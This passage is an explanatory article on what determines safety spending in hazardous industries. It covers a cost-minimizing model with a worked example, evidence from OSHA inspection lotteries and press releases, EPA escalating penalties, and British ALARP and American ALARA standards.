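# What determines how much firms in hazardous industries spend on safety

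## How a firm decides what to spend on safety

Safety spending is the money and staff time that a firm uses to make accidents less likely or less harmful. Refineries spend on relief valves, alarms, inspections of corroded pipe and enough trained operators to start up units safely. Airlines spend on maintenance and simulator hours, mines on ventilation and roof support, and drug makers on testing and clean production lines. In all these industries, a serious accident is unlikely in any one year, but much of the harm can fall on people outside the company.

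Many parties can influence how much a firm spends on safety. Regulators set rules and send inspectors, courts award damages, insurers set premiums, and investors and customers may leave after an accident. Economists and legal scholars have studied the question in roughly its present form since the early 1970s, and most start from the same simple model, in which a firm weighs the cost of prevention against the cost of accidents.

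### The model

Let x be what the firm spends on safety in a year, p(x) the chance of an accident that year, which falls as x rises, and L the loss that the firm itself would bear. The firm picks the x that minimizes x + p(x)L. The legal economist Steven Shavell sets out nearly this model in his survey article *Liability for Accidents* (2008), and he credits J. P. Brown with first showing, in 1973, how the main liability rules work in it.

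The firm's private optimum is the level of safety spending that minimizes the sum of that spending and its expected loss. At that level, another dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. The social optimum minimizes the same sum, but with the firm's loss, L, replaced by the harm to everyone, including the firm. Both optimums leave some risk, because past some point another dollar of prevention prevents less than a dollar of harm. The two are the same only when the firm bears the full cost of its accidents.

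The model assumes that the firm cares only about its long-run average cost and that all accidents are of one kind. The second simplification matters a good deal, as the end of this section shows.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a plant that spends nothing on safety has a 1% chance of disaster each year, and a disaster would do $10 billion of harm in total. Each additional $10 million of yearly safety spending cuts the remaining chance by a little under two thirds, so the yearly chance of disaster at spending x is p(x) = 1% × exp(−x/$10 million).

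The last dollar should save exactly a dollar, so the best x solves

0.01 × exp(−x/$10 million) × L/$10 million = 1,

which rearranges to x = $10 million × ln(L/$1 billion). If L is the full $10 billion, x comes to about $23 million a year and the remaining chance is 0.1%, or one disaster in a thousand years. Now suppose the firm can lose only $2 billion. Its best x drops to about $6.9 million, and the chance is 0.5%, one disaster in two hundred years.

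Spending $6.9 million a year on safety instead of $23 million is in the firm's financial interest. The higher amount would cost it another $16.1 million a year and reduce its own expected loss by only $8 million. The other $32 million a year in avoided harm would benefit people who are not paying for it. Counting everyone, spending the lower amount results in a net loss of about $24 million a year.

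The formula also has a threshold. A firm that stands to lose less than $1 billion spends nothing, because even its first dollar of prevention saves less than a dollar. The exact numbers depend on the assumed exponential curve, but for any p that falls with spending, a larger L never leads the firm to spend less.

A firm that does $10 billion of harm may lose only $2 billion because it doesn't own enough to pay more, because the law caps what it owes, or because victims can't always trace the harm to its source. If victims succeed one time in five, the firm expects to pay $2 billion for $10 billion of harm, and Shavell notes that courts could restore the incentive by multiplying damages by five. Customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for it, so danger to them lowers the firm's price even without lawsuits, but danger to a plant's neighbors has no such effect. For such third-party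 harm, Shavell argues in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* that liability should generally equal the harm, because the firm then takes proper care and its prices reflect the full cost of production.

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if its care fell below the court's standard. A firm that meets a well-chosen standard therefore takes the right amount of care but has no reason to count the harm that remains. In the example, a plant spending $23 million still causes $10 million a year in expected harm. The company doesn't pay for that harm, so it builds too many such plants.

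### Where each influence enters

Each pressure on a firm works on one part of x + p(x)L.

A safety rule sets a minimum for x. It changes what a firm spends only if the minimum is above what the firm would spend anyway and breaking the rule is expensive. With $2 billion at stake, a minimum of $15 million would cost the firm a net $2.5 million or so a year, so the firm would not comply if the expected yearly penalty were smaller than that. The regulator also has to set the minimum without knowing each plant's p(x). In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) concludes that regulation alone does not reduce risk by the right amount because regulators lack this information.

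Damages, a fall in the share price and lost customers all change L. Insurance replaces the uncertain loss with a premium. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charges accordingly, the premium equals p(x)L and the firm faces the same choice as before. If the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, prevention saves the firm nothing on the insured part of the loss, so it has less reason to take care. Insurers call this moral hazard, and Shavell gives it as the reason that cover is typically partial when insurers cannot observe care.

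A firm's expected loss from an accident is the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Managers who believe the probability is half its true size therefore spend as though they had half as much to lose. A firm short of cash may also spend less on safety because it treats a dollar spent this year as costing it more than a dollar.

| Situation of the plant | Yearly spending | Chance of disaster per year |
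|---|---|---|
| Bears the full $10 billion | $23.0 million | 0.10% |
| Bears $2 billion | $6.9 million | 0.50% |
| Bears $3 billion, after heavier damages or market losses | $11.0 million | 0.33% |
| Bears $2 billion and obeys a $15 million floor | $15.0 million | 0.22% |
| Bears $2 billion, half of it insured at a flat premium | nothing | 1.00% |
| Bears $2 billion, managers halve the chance in their estimates | nothing | 1.00% |

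The last two rows land exactly on the $1 billion threshold, so their zeros owe something to the numbers chosen.

### What researchers can observe

To test any of this, it would help to know x, the amount a firm spends on safety. Outsiders rarely know it, and the firm itself may not. For example, a new pump may raise output and also leak less, but the accountant records a single purchase, with no separate figure for safety.

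The closest thing to direct data on safety spending in the United States is data on pollution control. The Census Bureau ran the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures survey, or PACE, every year from 1973 to 1994 except 1987, then again for 1999 and 2005. The 2005 round, the last according to the Census Bureau's page on the survey, sampled about 20,000 manufacturing plants with 20 or more employees. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*, puts the 2005 totals at $5.9 billion of capital spending and $20.7 billion of operating costs, compared with $10.0 billion and $24.7 billion in 1994 at the same prices. Operating costs were less than 1% of the plants' output in both years. The Census Bureau's report on the 2005 results attributes $2.1 billion of the capital spending to preventing pollution and $3.1 billion to treating or capturing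 it. These figures cover only manufacturers. For American business as a whole, the Congressional Research Service, in *Environmental Protection* (1997), reported $65 billion of pollution control spending in 1994, from another annual series that the government has also ended.

Some of this is safety spending in the sense used here. The Census Bureau's *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines* (2006) told plants to count maintenance, training and housekeeping that prevent leaks and spills. They left out worker health and safety, head-office spending not billed to the plant, and any project undertaken mainly for profit. If equipment served both environmental and other purposes, the plant had to estimate the environmental share, for instance from the horsepower of its motors. The totals also mix spending that regulators required with spending that firms chose,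 so they don't show what level of spending is best for the firms themselves.

The quality of the survey answers is also a concern. Becker and Shadbegian (2007), in *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing*, consider the 1999 data of limited use, and the EPA calls most direct comparisons between 1999 and 2005 essentially meaningless. Before the 2005 round, the agency had contractors test a new form at 18 plants and check the answers against independent cost estimates, which is more checking than most data on safety spending get.

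Accident investigators sometimes examine a company's budgets. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) did so after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. Its final report (2007) has sections on budget cuts in 1999–2000 and 2005 and on lack of investment. According to CBS News, the board found that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left the refinery vulnerable, and that BP ordered a 25 percent cut soon after the two companies merged in 1998. Such reports are about the most direct public evidence of what firms spend on safety, but they cover only plants that had a disaster. Nobody investigates a refinery that cut as deeply and was lucky, so the reports cannot show how much a given cut raises the risk.

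Most studies use a proxy for safety spending. Some count injuries or spills, but these also depend on luck and on how dangerous the work is. Others use the date a plant installed a piece of equipment, which shows when the firm bought it but not whether anyone has maintained it since.

Injury counts depend more on luck than most managers assume. The usual American measure is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) calculated that a firm with one such injury in 200,000 hours probably has an underlying rate between 0.18 and 5.66. They also fitted models to 15 years of monthly records from ten construction firms and concluded that 96 to 98% of the variation was random. A firm's past rate helped predict its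 future rate only with more than 100 months of data.

Luck makes it hard to compare two contractors. It matters less in research that averages over thousands of plants, where much of it cancels out, but a study of a few dozen firms over a year or two deserves suspicion.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Even a good proxy does not show what caused it to change. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched the injury records of 1,086 American facilities holding dangerous chemicals with their reports of chemical accidents from 1996 to 2000. Facilities that had an accident with deaths, evacuations, environmental damage or major property damage had everyday injury rates 24% lower than the rest. Industries differ in both injury rates and chemical hazards. Poultry processors injure many workers but hold modest amounts of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical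 plants injure fewer workers but hold more of these chemicals. After adjusting for the quantity and danger of the chemicals on site, the paper found no statistically significant link in either direction.

This kind of adjustment works only for measured differences. Two other designs do better, and much of the evidence in later sections comes from them.

A randomized comparison assigns a treatment by chance. For example, an agency might draw lots to choose which plants on a list to inspect. The chosen plants and the others then differ only by luck, in both measured and unmeasured ways, so a later gap in injuries larger than luck would produce is the effect of the inspections. If the other plants hear about the inspections and improve safety too, which is called spillover, the gap understates the effect. Researchers also cannot assign bankruptcies or oil spills by chance.

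A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a place that adopts a policy with the change in a place that doesn't. Suppose spills fall from 10 to 6 per 100 plants in a state that tightens its liability law, and from 9 to 8 in a neighboring state with no new law. The estimated effect is the fall of 4 minus the fall of 1, or 3 fewer spills per 100 plants. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the states and any trend they share. The method assumes that spills in the two states would have moved in parallel without the law, which researchers can check for the years before the law but not for the years after it. Legislators often act just after a run of bad accidents, when the rate was likely to fall anyway, and the method then overstates the law's effect.

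### Fewer injuries, same disasters

Studies of both designs usually measure injuries or small spills, because disasters are too rare to analyze statistically. In Elliott and colleagues' data, one in 900 of the 15,219 facilities reporting to the EPA had a fatal chemical accident in about five years. What these studies can show about disasters therefore depends heavily on whether plants with fewer minor injuries are also less likely to have an explosion.

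The evidence linking injury rates to serious accidents looks thin. Elliott and colleagues found weak signs that facilities with very high injury rates also had more chemical accidents that hurt people, but this could easily be chance. Their matched sample had only 53 facilities with an accident in the more severe category, too few to rule out a moderate link. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between injury rates and deaths in the construction firms they studied. The trade magazine ENR has noted the same pattern across the construction industry, where recordable injuries fell over a decade without a matching fall in the death rate.

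Including two kinds of accident in the model may explain this. A firm has one budget for preventing slips, falls and cuts and another for preventing corroded pipes and overfilled towers, each with its own p and L. Money spent on the first is recovered quickly through lower workers' compensation costs, as Elliott and colleagues observe, whereas the savings from preventing an explosion are distant and hard to see. A manager can raise the first budget, cut the second and report a better injury rate every year. This seems to have happened at BP's American refineries. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded that the company had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". Regulators can make the same mistake. The CSB's Texas City report, as quoted by CBS News, criticized the federal workplace safety agency for concentrating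 on plants with high injury rates at the expense of attention to rarer catastrophes.

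## Inspections, fines and public naming

Whether a cost-minimizing firm obeys a safety rule depends on the expected penalty for breaking it. The expected penalty in a given year is the chance that an inspector visits, times the chance that the inspector notices the violation, times the fine.

### The expected penalty for a typical violation

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts enforce most workplace safety rules. The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, estimates that federal OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years, according to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The average federal fine for a serious violation was $4,678 in fiscal year 2025. If the inspector always notices the violation, the expected penalty is

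(1/191) × 1 × $4,678 ≈ $24 a year.

If the inspector notices the violation half the time, the expected fine is $12 a year. On these numbers, a company that would have to spend $1,000 a year to comply saves money by breaking the rule. Even if inspectors noticed every violation when they visited, the fine would have to exceed $191,000 before complying was cheaper. The AFL-CIO campaigns for tougher enforcement, but the government's own figures also imply that visits are rare. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* lists about 1,850 federal and state inspectors for more than 8 million worksites.

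Some firms face a higher expected penalty than this. Penalties for willful violations are about ten times as high as those for other types, according to *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement*, a note to employers from the law firm Haynes Boone. That would raise the expected penalty to roughly $245. Inspectors also visit workplaces with bad injury records more often. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a federal program that chose by lottery which of these workplaces to inspect. Within three years, inspectors had still visited 24% of the workplaces that were not chosen. That is about 8% a year, which makes the expected penalty for one serious violation about $370.

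OSHA inspects after a worker's death, so the chance of an inspection matters less in fatal cases. The median federal fine in these cases was $16,550. At the national rate of 3.3 deaths per 100,000 workers, a company with 100 employees should expect to pay about $55 a year in such fines.

The gap is much wider for a plant that could cause a disaster. The hypothetical plant in the previous section loses a net $2.5 million a year by obeying a $15 million floor on safety spending. If it has an 8% chance of inspection each year, the fine for ignoring the floor would have to exceed $31 million to make obeying worthwhile. The economist Matthew Johnson calculated in the working paper *Regulation by Shaming* (2017) that only about 1% of OSHA inspections between 2009 and 2013 led to total penalties above roughly $40,000.

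### Do inspections reduce injuries?

Fines this small should have little effect, and early studies found no relation between OSHA inspections and injuries. Levine's 2012 testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, lists three such studies published between 1979 and 1991, including one by W. K. Viscusi. It also lists five from 1993 to 2012, three of them involving Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff, that found injuries fell after at least some inspections.

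None of the eight used random assignment, and OSHA does not pick most of the workplaces it inspects at random. Of its 30,273 federal inspections in fiscal year 2025, 16,311 were unplanned visits prompted by events such as accidents, complaints and referrals, according to OSHA's *Current Enforcement Summary*.

This selection can bias a comparison in either direction. Workplaces with accidents and complaints tend to be more dangerous, so inspected workplaces have more injuries than others, and inspections look useless or harmful. But suppose a warehouse that averages 5 injuries a year has 12 in one year through bad luck. The spike prompts an inspection, and the next year the warehouse has 5 again. In a before-and-after comparison, the inspection would appear to have prevented 7 injuries.

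Levine points out that the data are also flawed because most earlier studies used the injury logs that employers keep for OSHA, and inspectors often order employers to keep fuller logs. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

California's state agency, Cal/OSHA, made it possible to avoid these problems by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. In *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others, each the closest match by number of employees in the same industry and region. All were single-site firms with at least 10 employees. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because an inspection does not change an employer's reasons for recording those claims.

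Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the comparison firms, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, with an interval of 8.3% to 51.3%. There was some evidence that the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections hurt the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the comparison firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimates for employment, payroll and sales were all slightly positive. However, the confidence interval for sales runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so inspections could have reduced sales by several percent without the study detecting it.

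The word "randomized" in the title also slightly overstates the study's design. Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they built the comparison group by matching. For this reason, the Department of Labor rated the evidence of causation as "moderate" in a review. The comparison group may also include a few firms that Cal/OSHA selected but inspectors skipped. However, injuries in the two groups followed similar trends before the inspections, which supports the comparison.

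The savings are hard to reconcile with the simple model of a cost-minimizing firm, which would have prevented these injuries without an inspection if doing so were cheap. Workers' compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year at these firms, so a 26% fall saves the employer and its insurer about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. Levine's higher estimate of $98,000 to $197,000 includes indirect costs such as lost production, based on a multiplier from an insurer's survey of executives, so the lower figure is safer to use. Even $33,000 is far more than the expected fine.

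Levine suggests that inspectors get firms to fix specific violations, give them information, or make managers more aware of safety. The study did not measure what firms spent on the improvements, so they may have cost more than they saved.

The same researchers then studied the federal inspection lottery, which covered workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. Their sample had 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' summary, the pre-specified analysis found that being picked for inspection reduced injuries that led to days off work by 3% over four years, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Only about 80% of the workplaces picked were inspected, so the reduction per inspection was 4%, or 0.8 injuries. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or about $4,250 for each injury avoided.

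*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect for the federal program, with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, or 9%. The longer period may explain some of the difference. The smaller estimate also isn't adjusted for workplaces that OSHA passed over and then inspected later, which makes the inspected and uninspected groups more alike. The larger figure is probably closer to the effect of a visit, although the researchers chose the method for the smaller one before seeing the results. On either estimate, inspections prevent a modest share of ordinary injuries at a low cost to the government.

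### Naming violators in the press

In May 2009, OSHA told most of its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. David Michaels, then the agency's head, called this "regulation by shaming". OSHA did not announce the cutoffs publicly.

A plant fined $39,000 is probably much like one fined $41,000, but only the second was supposed to get a press release. Johnson therefore compared what happened around plants just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. Fines did not bunch on either side of the cutoff, which suggests that neither inspectors nor employers were manipulating the amounts.

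Local newspapers and trade magazines were the main outlets for these stories, so he looked at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers. OSHA offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per visit at neighbors of plants just above the cutoff than at neighbors of plants just below it. If press releases account for that whole difference, each one reduced violations by 0.45/0.26, or about 1.7 per visit, which is 73% of the 2.36 average at neighbors of plants below the cutoff.

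Dividing by 0.26 also multiplies any error in the 0.45 by almost four, so the 73% is less certain than the finding that there is an effect. Johnson found no effect on workplaces in other sectors and none at made-up cutoffs. For the period before 2009, he found an effect only in the two regions that already used a $40,000 cutoff.

In a 2017 draft, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need at least 40 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. That figure left out workplaces farther away and those OSHA never inspected. The published version, Johnson (2020), raised the estimate to 210. Because the estimate changed so much, it is best taken only as a sign that press releases achieve a lot for the effort they take.

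Johnson doubts that employers improved because the stories made them think OSHA was more likely to fine them too. Neighboring employers improved at least as much on rules that the published case had not involved. The publicized plants, which already knew about OSHA's enforcement, seem to have improved as well, though that sample was small. The effect on neighbors appeared only in areas with strong unions. Johnson concludes that employers fear how workers will respond to the information, such as by quitting or demanding better conditions. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the published paper, notes that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the policy.

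This kind of publicity increases the loss a firm expects if it is caught, even if the fine stays the same. But its effect depends on someone with bargaining power caring about the violation. Workers have a direct interest in missing guardrails, but people living near a chemical plant don't negotiate wages with it, so publicity might do less to reduce harm to third parties.

### Choosing whom to inspect

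OSHA inspections have become less frequent. The agency made 34,696 federal inspections in fiscal year 2024, about 15% more than in 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone cites internal OSHA statistics showing that inspections fell 20% between April–September 2024 and the same months of 2025, and that citations for willful violations fell 42%.

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict which workplaces would benefit most from an inspection. They calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting those workplaces, and that inspecting the ones where it expected the most injuries would have worked almost as well.

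Injury records can also mislead inspectors. A University of Pennsylvania researcher argues in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* that targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that fully comply with the rules, while missing firms that underreport injuries and firms with dangerous conditions that "have not yet caused grave harm". Johnson and colleagues' result doesn't answer the last objection, because they measure success in injuries prevented, which gives little weight to hazards that haven't yet injured anyone.

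Mines are an exception because federal law requires inspectors to visit each one several times a year. Mine operators can count on a visit, so the expected penalty depends almost entirely on what the inspector notices and how large the fine is. Common Dreams, a news site, quotes a claim that the Mine Safety and Health Administration no longer has enough inspectors to meet this requirement. The AFL-CIO says the agency has stopped its "impact inspections", which focused on mines with poor records.

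### Penalties that rise for repeat violators

A regulator with small fines can still deter violations by threatening repeat offenders with much more attention. The EPA does this under the Clean Air Act. It classes a plant that breaks the rules as a violator, and one with severe or persistent violations as a "high priority violator". The averages below come from Blundell's *When Threats Become Credible* (2019). The last column is their product, so it is only approximate.

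| Status of plant | Inspections per quarter | Fines per inspection | Implied fines per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 0.20 | $45 | $36 |
| Violator | 0.27 | $302 | $330 |
| High priority violator | 1.12 | $5,941 | $26,600 |

A first violation costs a plant little by itself, but it brings the plant closer to high priority status, in which every later violation is expensive. A plant can leave that status only after resolving all its outstanding violations, including any that inspectors found after it entered.

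*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes escalating fines at a large oil refinery in Texas. In 2011, during work to improve efficiency, a valve that should have been open was closed. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high priority violator. The fine for a small release in 2012, similar to ones before 2011, was double what it would otherwise have been. More releases and fines followed until the refinery made two investments in pollution control and monitoring. It returned to normal status in 2013.

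Their data cover 107,705 plants in the most polluting sectors, including refineries, power stations and mines, from 2007 to 2013. Their study comes closer than the others in this section to observing safety spending directly. They counted an investment mainly when EPA records showed a plant had resolved an environmental problem, and checked this measure against Texas records of changes to pollution control equipment. Ordinary violators invested in 4.9% of quarters and high priority violators in 17.5%.

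The measure doesn't include dollar amounts and misses small improvements to a plant's processes. It also can't show how much of the gap is due to enforcement, because high priority violators have more to fix. When plants with no violations invested, they were more likely to break the rules in the next two quarters. The researchers interpreted these investments as being for production and did not count them.

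Blundell and colleagues then built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing against the cost of continued scrutiny. They used it to simulate an EPA that ignored a plant's history. With the same total fines, damage from pollution would be 164% higher. Keeping damage constant would require fines 519% higher. These numbers depend on the model, but their direction matches the theory's prediction that low fines for most plants are enough if a few plants face much higher ones.

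Florida provides a test that does not depend on a model. In 2012, the EPA found that the state's penalties for high priority violations were too low, and the state raised them while changing little for plants without such violations. Blundell compared Florida's plants with similar plants in nearby states before and after the change. Emissions fell by about 31% across Florida's plants, and compliance rose most at plants that were already in violation. Plants that were not high priority violators improved too, which suggests they were responding to the threat of higher penalties later. But 31% is a large response to a change that directly affected few plants, and Blundell says the findings don't rule out other explanations.

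### Injuries and major accidents

Most of this evidence is about injuries and routine emissions. As the previous section showed, a plant's injury rate is only weakly linked to its chance of a major accident, so a 9% fall in injuries doesn't imply a 9% fall in explosions.

Johnson's study of press releases has some evidence on more serious accidents. He counted the inspections that OSHA opened after a death or the hospitalization of three or more workers. Over three years, neighbors of plants just above the cutoff for a press release had 47% fewer of these inspections than neighbors of plants just below it. But the difference was small in absolute terms, at 0.13 inspections per group of neighbors, and one worker's fatal fall counts the same as an explosion. Most inspections in his data were at construction sites and factories.

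The kind of hazard an inspector notices probably matters as well. Johnson gives the example of a poultry plant in Georgia that OSHA fined $73,275 in 2009. Its violations included missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. An inspector can see these on a walk through the plant, whereas corrosion inside a refinery's pipes is much harder to find. Enforcing air pollution rules may bear more directly on major hazards, since a leak from an overpressured pipeline can also start a fire.

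Inspecting hazardous plants could be worthwhile even if it reduces the chance of disaster very little. The invented plant that stands to lose $2 billion has a 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster that does $10 billion of harm. An inspection that reduced that chance by 9% would prevent $4.5 million a year in expected harm. An inspection with a hundredth of that effect would still prevent $45,000 a year, about 13 times the cost of an ordinary OSHA inspection, although inspecting a refinery properly would presumably cost much more. But an agency that sends inspectors wherever they will prevent the most injuries would rarely visit a refinery with a good injury record.

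## Legal tests for how much safety is enough

Some safety rules require specific precautions, such as guardrails. But legislators cannot list in advance every precaution a refinery or reactor needs, so some laws require firms to keep reducing risk until the next reduction would cost too much for what it achieves. British law does this for nearly every workplace, and American law has done so for radiation for about 50 years. How much safety such a law requires depends on the monetary value it assigns to preventing a death and on how far cost may exceed benefit before a firm can stop.

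### "Reasonably practicable" in British law

The widow of a British miner sued the mine's owner, the National Coal Board, after part of an underground road collapsed and killed him. The law required owners to make such roads secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable". The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every mine. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal found for the widow, reasoning that only some roads needed shoring. Lord Justice Asquith said an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. The owner may leave the risk in place only by proving a "gross disproportion" between them, with the burden of removal far outweighing the risk.

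Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect, so far as is reasonably practicable, both their workers and other people whom the business puts at risk, such as a plant's neighbors. Engineers call this duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". If regulators prosecute, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the act, set out three levels of risk in its guidance *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The boundaries between them are rough guides, not legal limits.

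| Level | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the cost |
| Tolerable | Between the other two levels | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in 1,000,000 | Keep existing precautions in place |

An annual risk of 1 in 30,000, about the American average for death at work, is in the tolerable range. A firm with a risk in that range usually meets its legal duty by following established good practice in its industry, without any calculation. Calculation matters mainly at complex plants, where good practice does not settle how much safety is enough.

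Suppose a measure costs £1 million and lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 50 people over 20 years. It prevents

50 × 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.1 deaths.

A safety measure that costs £1 million and is expected to prevent 0.1 deaths has a benefit of £200,000, at an illustrative £2 million per death prevented. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the firm can refuse the measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the result depends on the factor used to define gross disproportion. With a factor of 3, the firm has to spend at most £600,000 and can refuse. With a factor of 10, the limit is £2 million, so the firm must install the measure.

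HSE has never set one factor for all cases. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis starts from the factors it proposed to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, which were up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk and 10 for members of the public at high risk. The firm can probably refuse the measure if the 50 people in the example are workers, but probably not if they are neighbors. This is because a measure can cut a person's risk by 1 in 10,000 only if the risk was at least that high to begin with, and for the public that is already the edge of the intolerable range.

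For the invented plant from the first section, the socially optimal spending on safety is $23 million a year, which leaves a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster. A disproportion factor of 3 requires the plant to keep spending as long as another dollar prevents more than 33 cents of harm. This raises spending to $34 million a year and lowers the chance of disaster to 1 in 3,000. A factor of 10 raises spending to $46 million and lowers the chance to 1 in 10,000.

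If the plant knows its own risk, the extra safety on these numbers costs society a net $4 million or $14 million a year, and an economist might call ALARP wasteful. But if its engineers put the chance of disaster at a third of the true value, a factor of 3 brings spending back to exactly $23 million.

### Who does the calculation

Shavell objected to safety rules because regulators don't know how each plant's risk responds to spending. ALARP partly avoids this problem by making the firm do the calculation. The firm knows its plant best, but it also gains from a low estimate of the risk.

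A firm with only $2 billion to lose would prefer to spend $6.9 million a year on safety at the hypothetical plant. To justify that under a factor of 3, it would have to understate the chance of disaster 15-fold. The plant's accident record would be unlikely to expose the error, because even with that spending the plant has a 90% chance of running 20 years without a disaster.

A safety analysis can confirm what its writers already believe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A few years earlier, the contractor BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to show that the operator has reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, and that a widespread belief that the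 Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined the work. One case can't show how common this problem is.

HSE limits how firms can use these calculations. Its guidance for offshore oil and gas rejects "reverse ALARP", in which a firm uses a cost-benefit calculation to justify removing an existing safeguard. HSE also suggests a limit on risk that doesn't depend on cost. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year, though the firm usually makes that estimate too.

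It is hard to measure how much ALARP raises safety spending, because the duty covers nearly all British employers and leaves no obvious comparison group. There also seems to be no equivalent of the inspection lotteries described in the previous section. The main argument that ALARP raises spending is that firms bear the burden of proof. A firm that can't show gross disproportion has to pay for the measure, so doubt about the numbers counts against it.

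### American cost-benefit review

Most American safety rules specify what firms must do. Under an executive order that President Clinton signed in 1993, agencies estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before issuing them, and a White House office reviews the estimates. Once a rule is final, a firm generally can't avoid it by showing that the costs of compliance exceed the benefits at its own plant.

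Agencies price the benefits using the value of a statistical life, which researchers mostly estimate from the extra pay people accept for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,370 a year for an additional 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, together they accept $13.7 million for one expected death. The Department of Transportation used a value of $13.7 million in 2024.

At that value, the measure in the British example prevents about $1.4 million of harm and costs about $1.3 million, so it narrowly passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. The American value is roughly five times the illustrative British one, which has much the same effect as a disproportion factor of 5. Comparing how strict the two countries are therefore requires both the value and the disproportion factor.

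Some American safety law does not rely on cost-benefit analysis. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that Congress had told OSHA to set the strictest feasible limits on toxic substances and had not required the agency to show that the benefits justify the costs.

Agencies' cost estimates depend partly on information from the firms that will have to pay, and those firms have a reason to overstate the cost. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later costs for 28 rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. Costs can also fall below forecasts because firms find cheaper ways to comply or because some don't comply at all, so this doesn't prove that firms exaggerated. But it suggests that errors in cost estimates are more likely to make cost-benefit review reject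 a good rule than approve a bad one.

### ALARA and the price of a dose

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and other users of radioactive material. It limits workers to 5 rem of radiation a year and members of the public to 0.1 rem from a licensed site. For comparison, the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources, mostly natural radiation and medical scans. The NRC has also required licensees to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below those limits.

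ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. If a threshold existed, there would be no reason to reduce doses below it. Under the linear model, every reduction lowers the risk, so licensees need a way to decide when to stop.

In its own analyses, the NRC values avoided radiation exposure at $5,200 per person-rem, as of 2022. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. The NRC got this figure by multiplying a $9 million value of a statistical life by 0.00058, the estimated chance that one rem causes a fatal cancer. By this standard, shielding that costs $50,000 is worth buying if it saves maintenance crews 20 person-rem, at $2,500 each, but not if it saves only 5, at $10,000 each.

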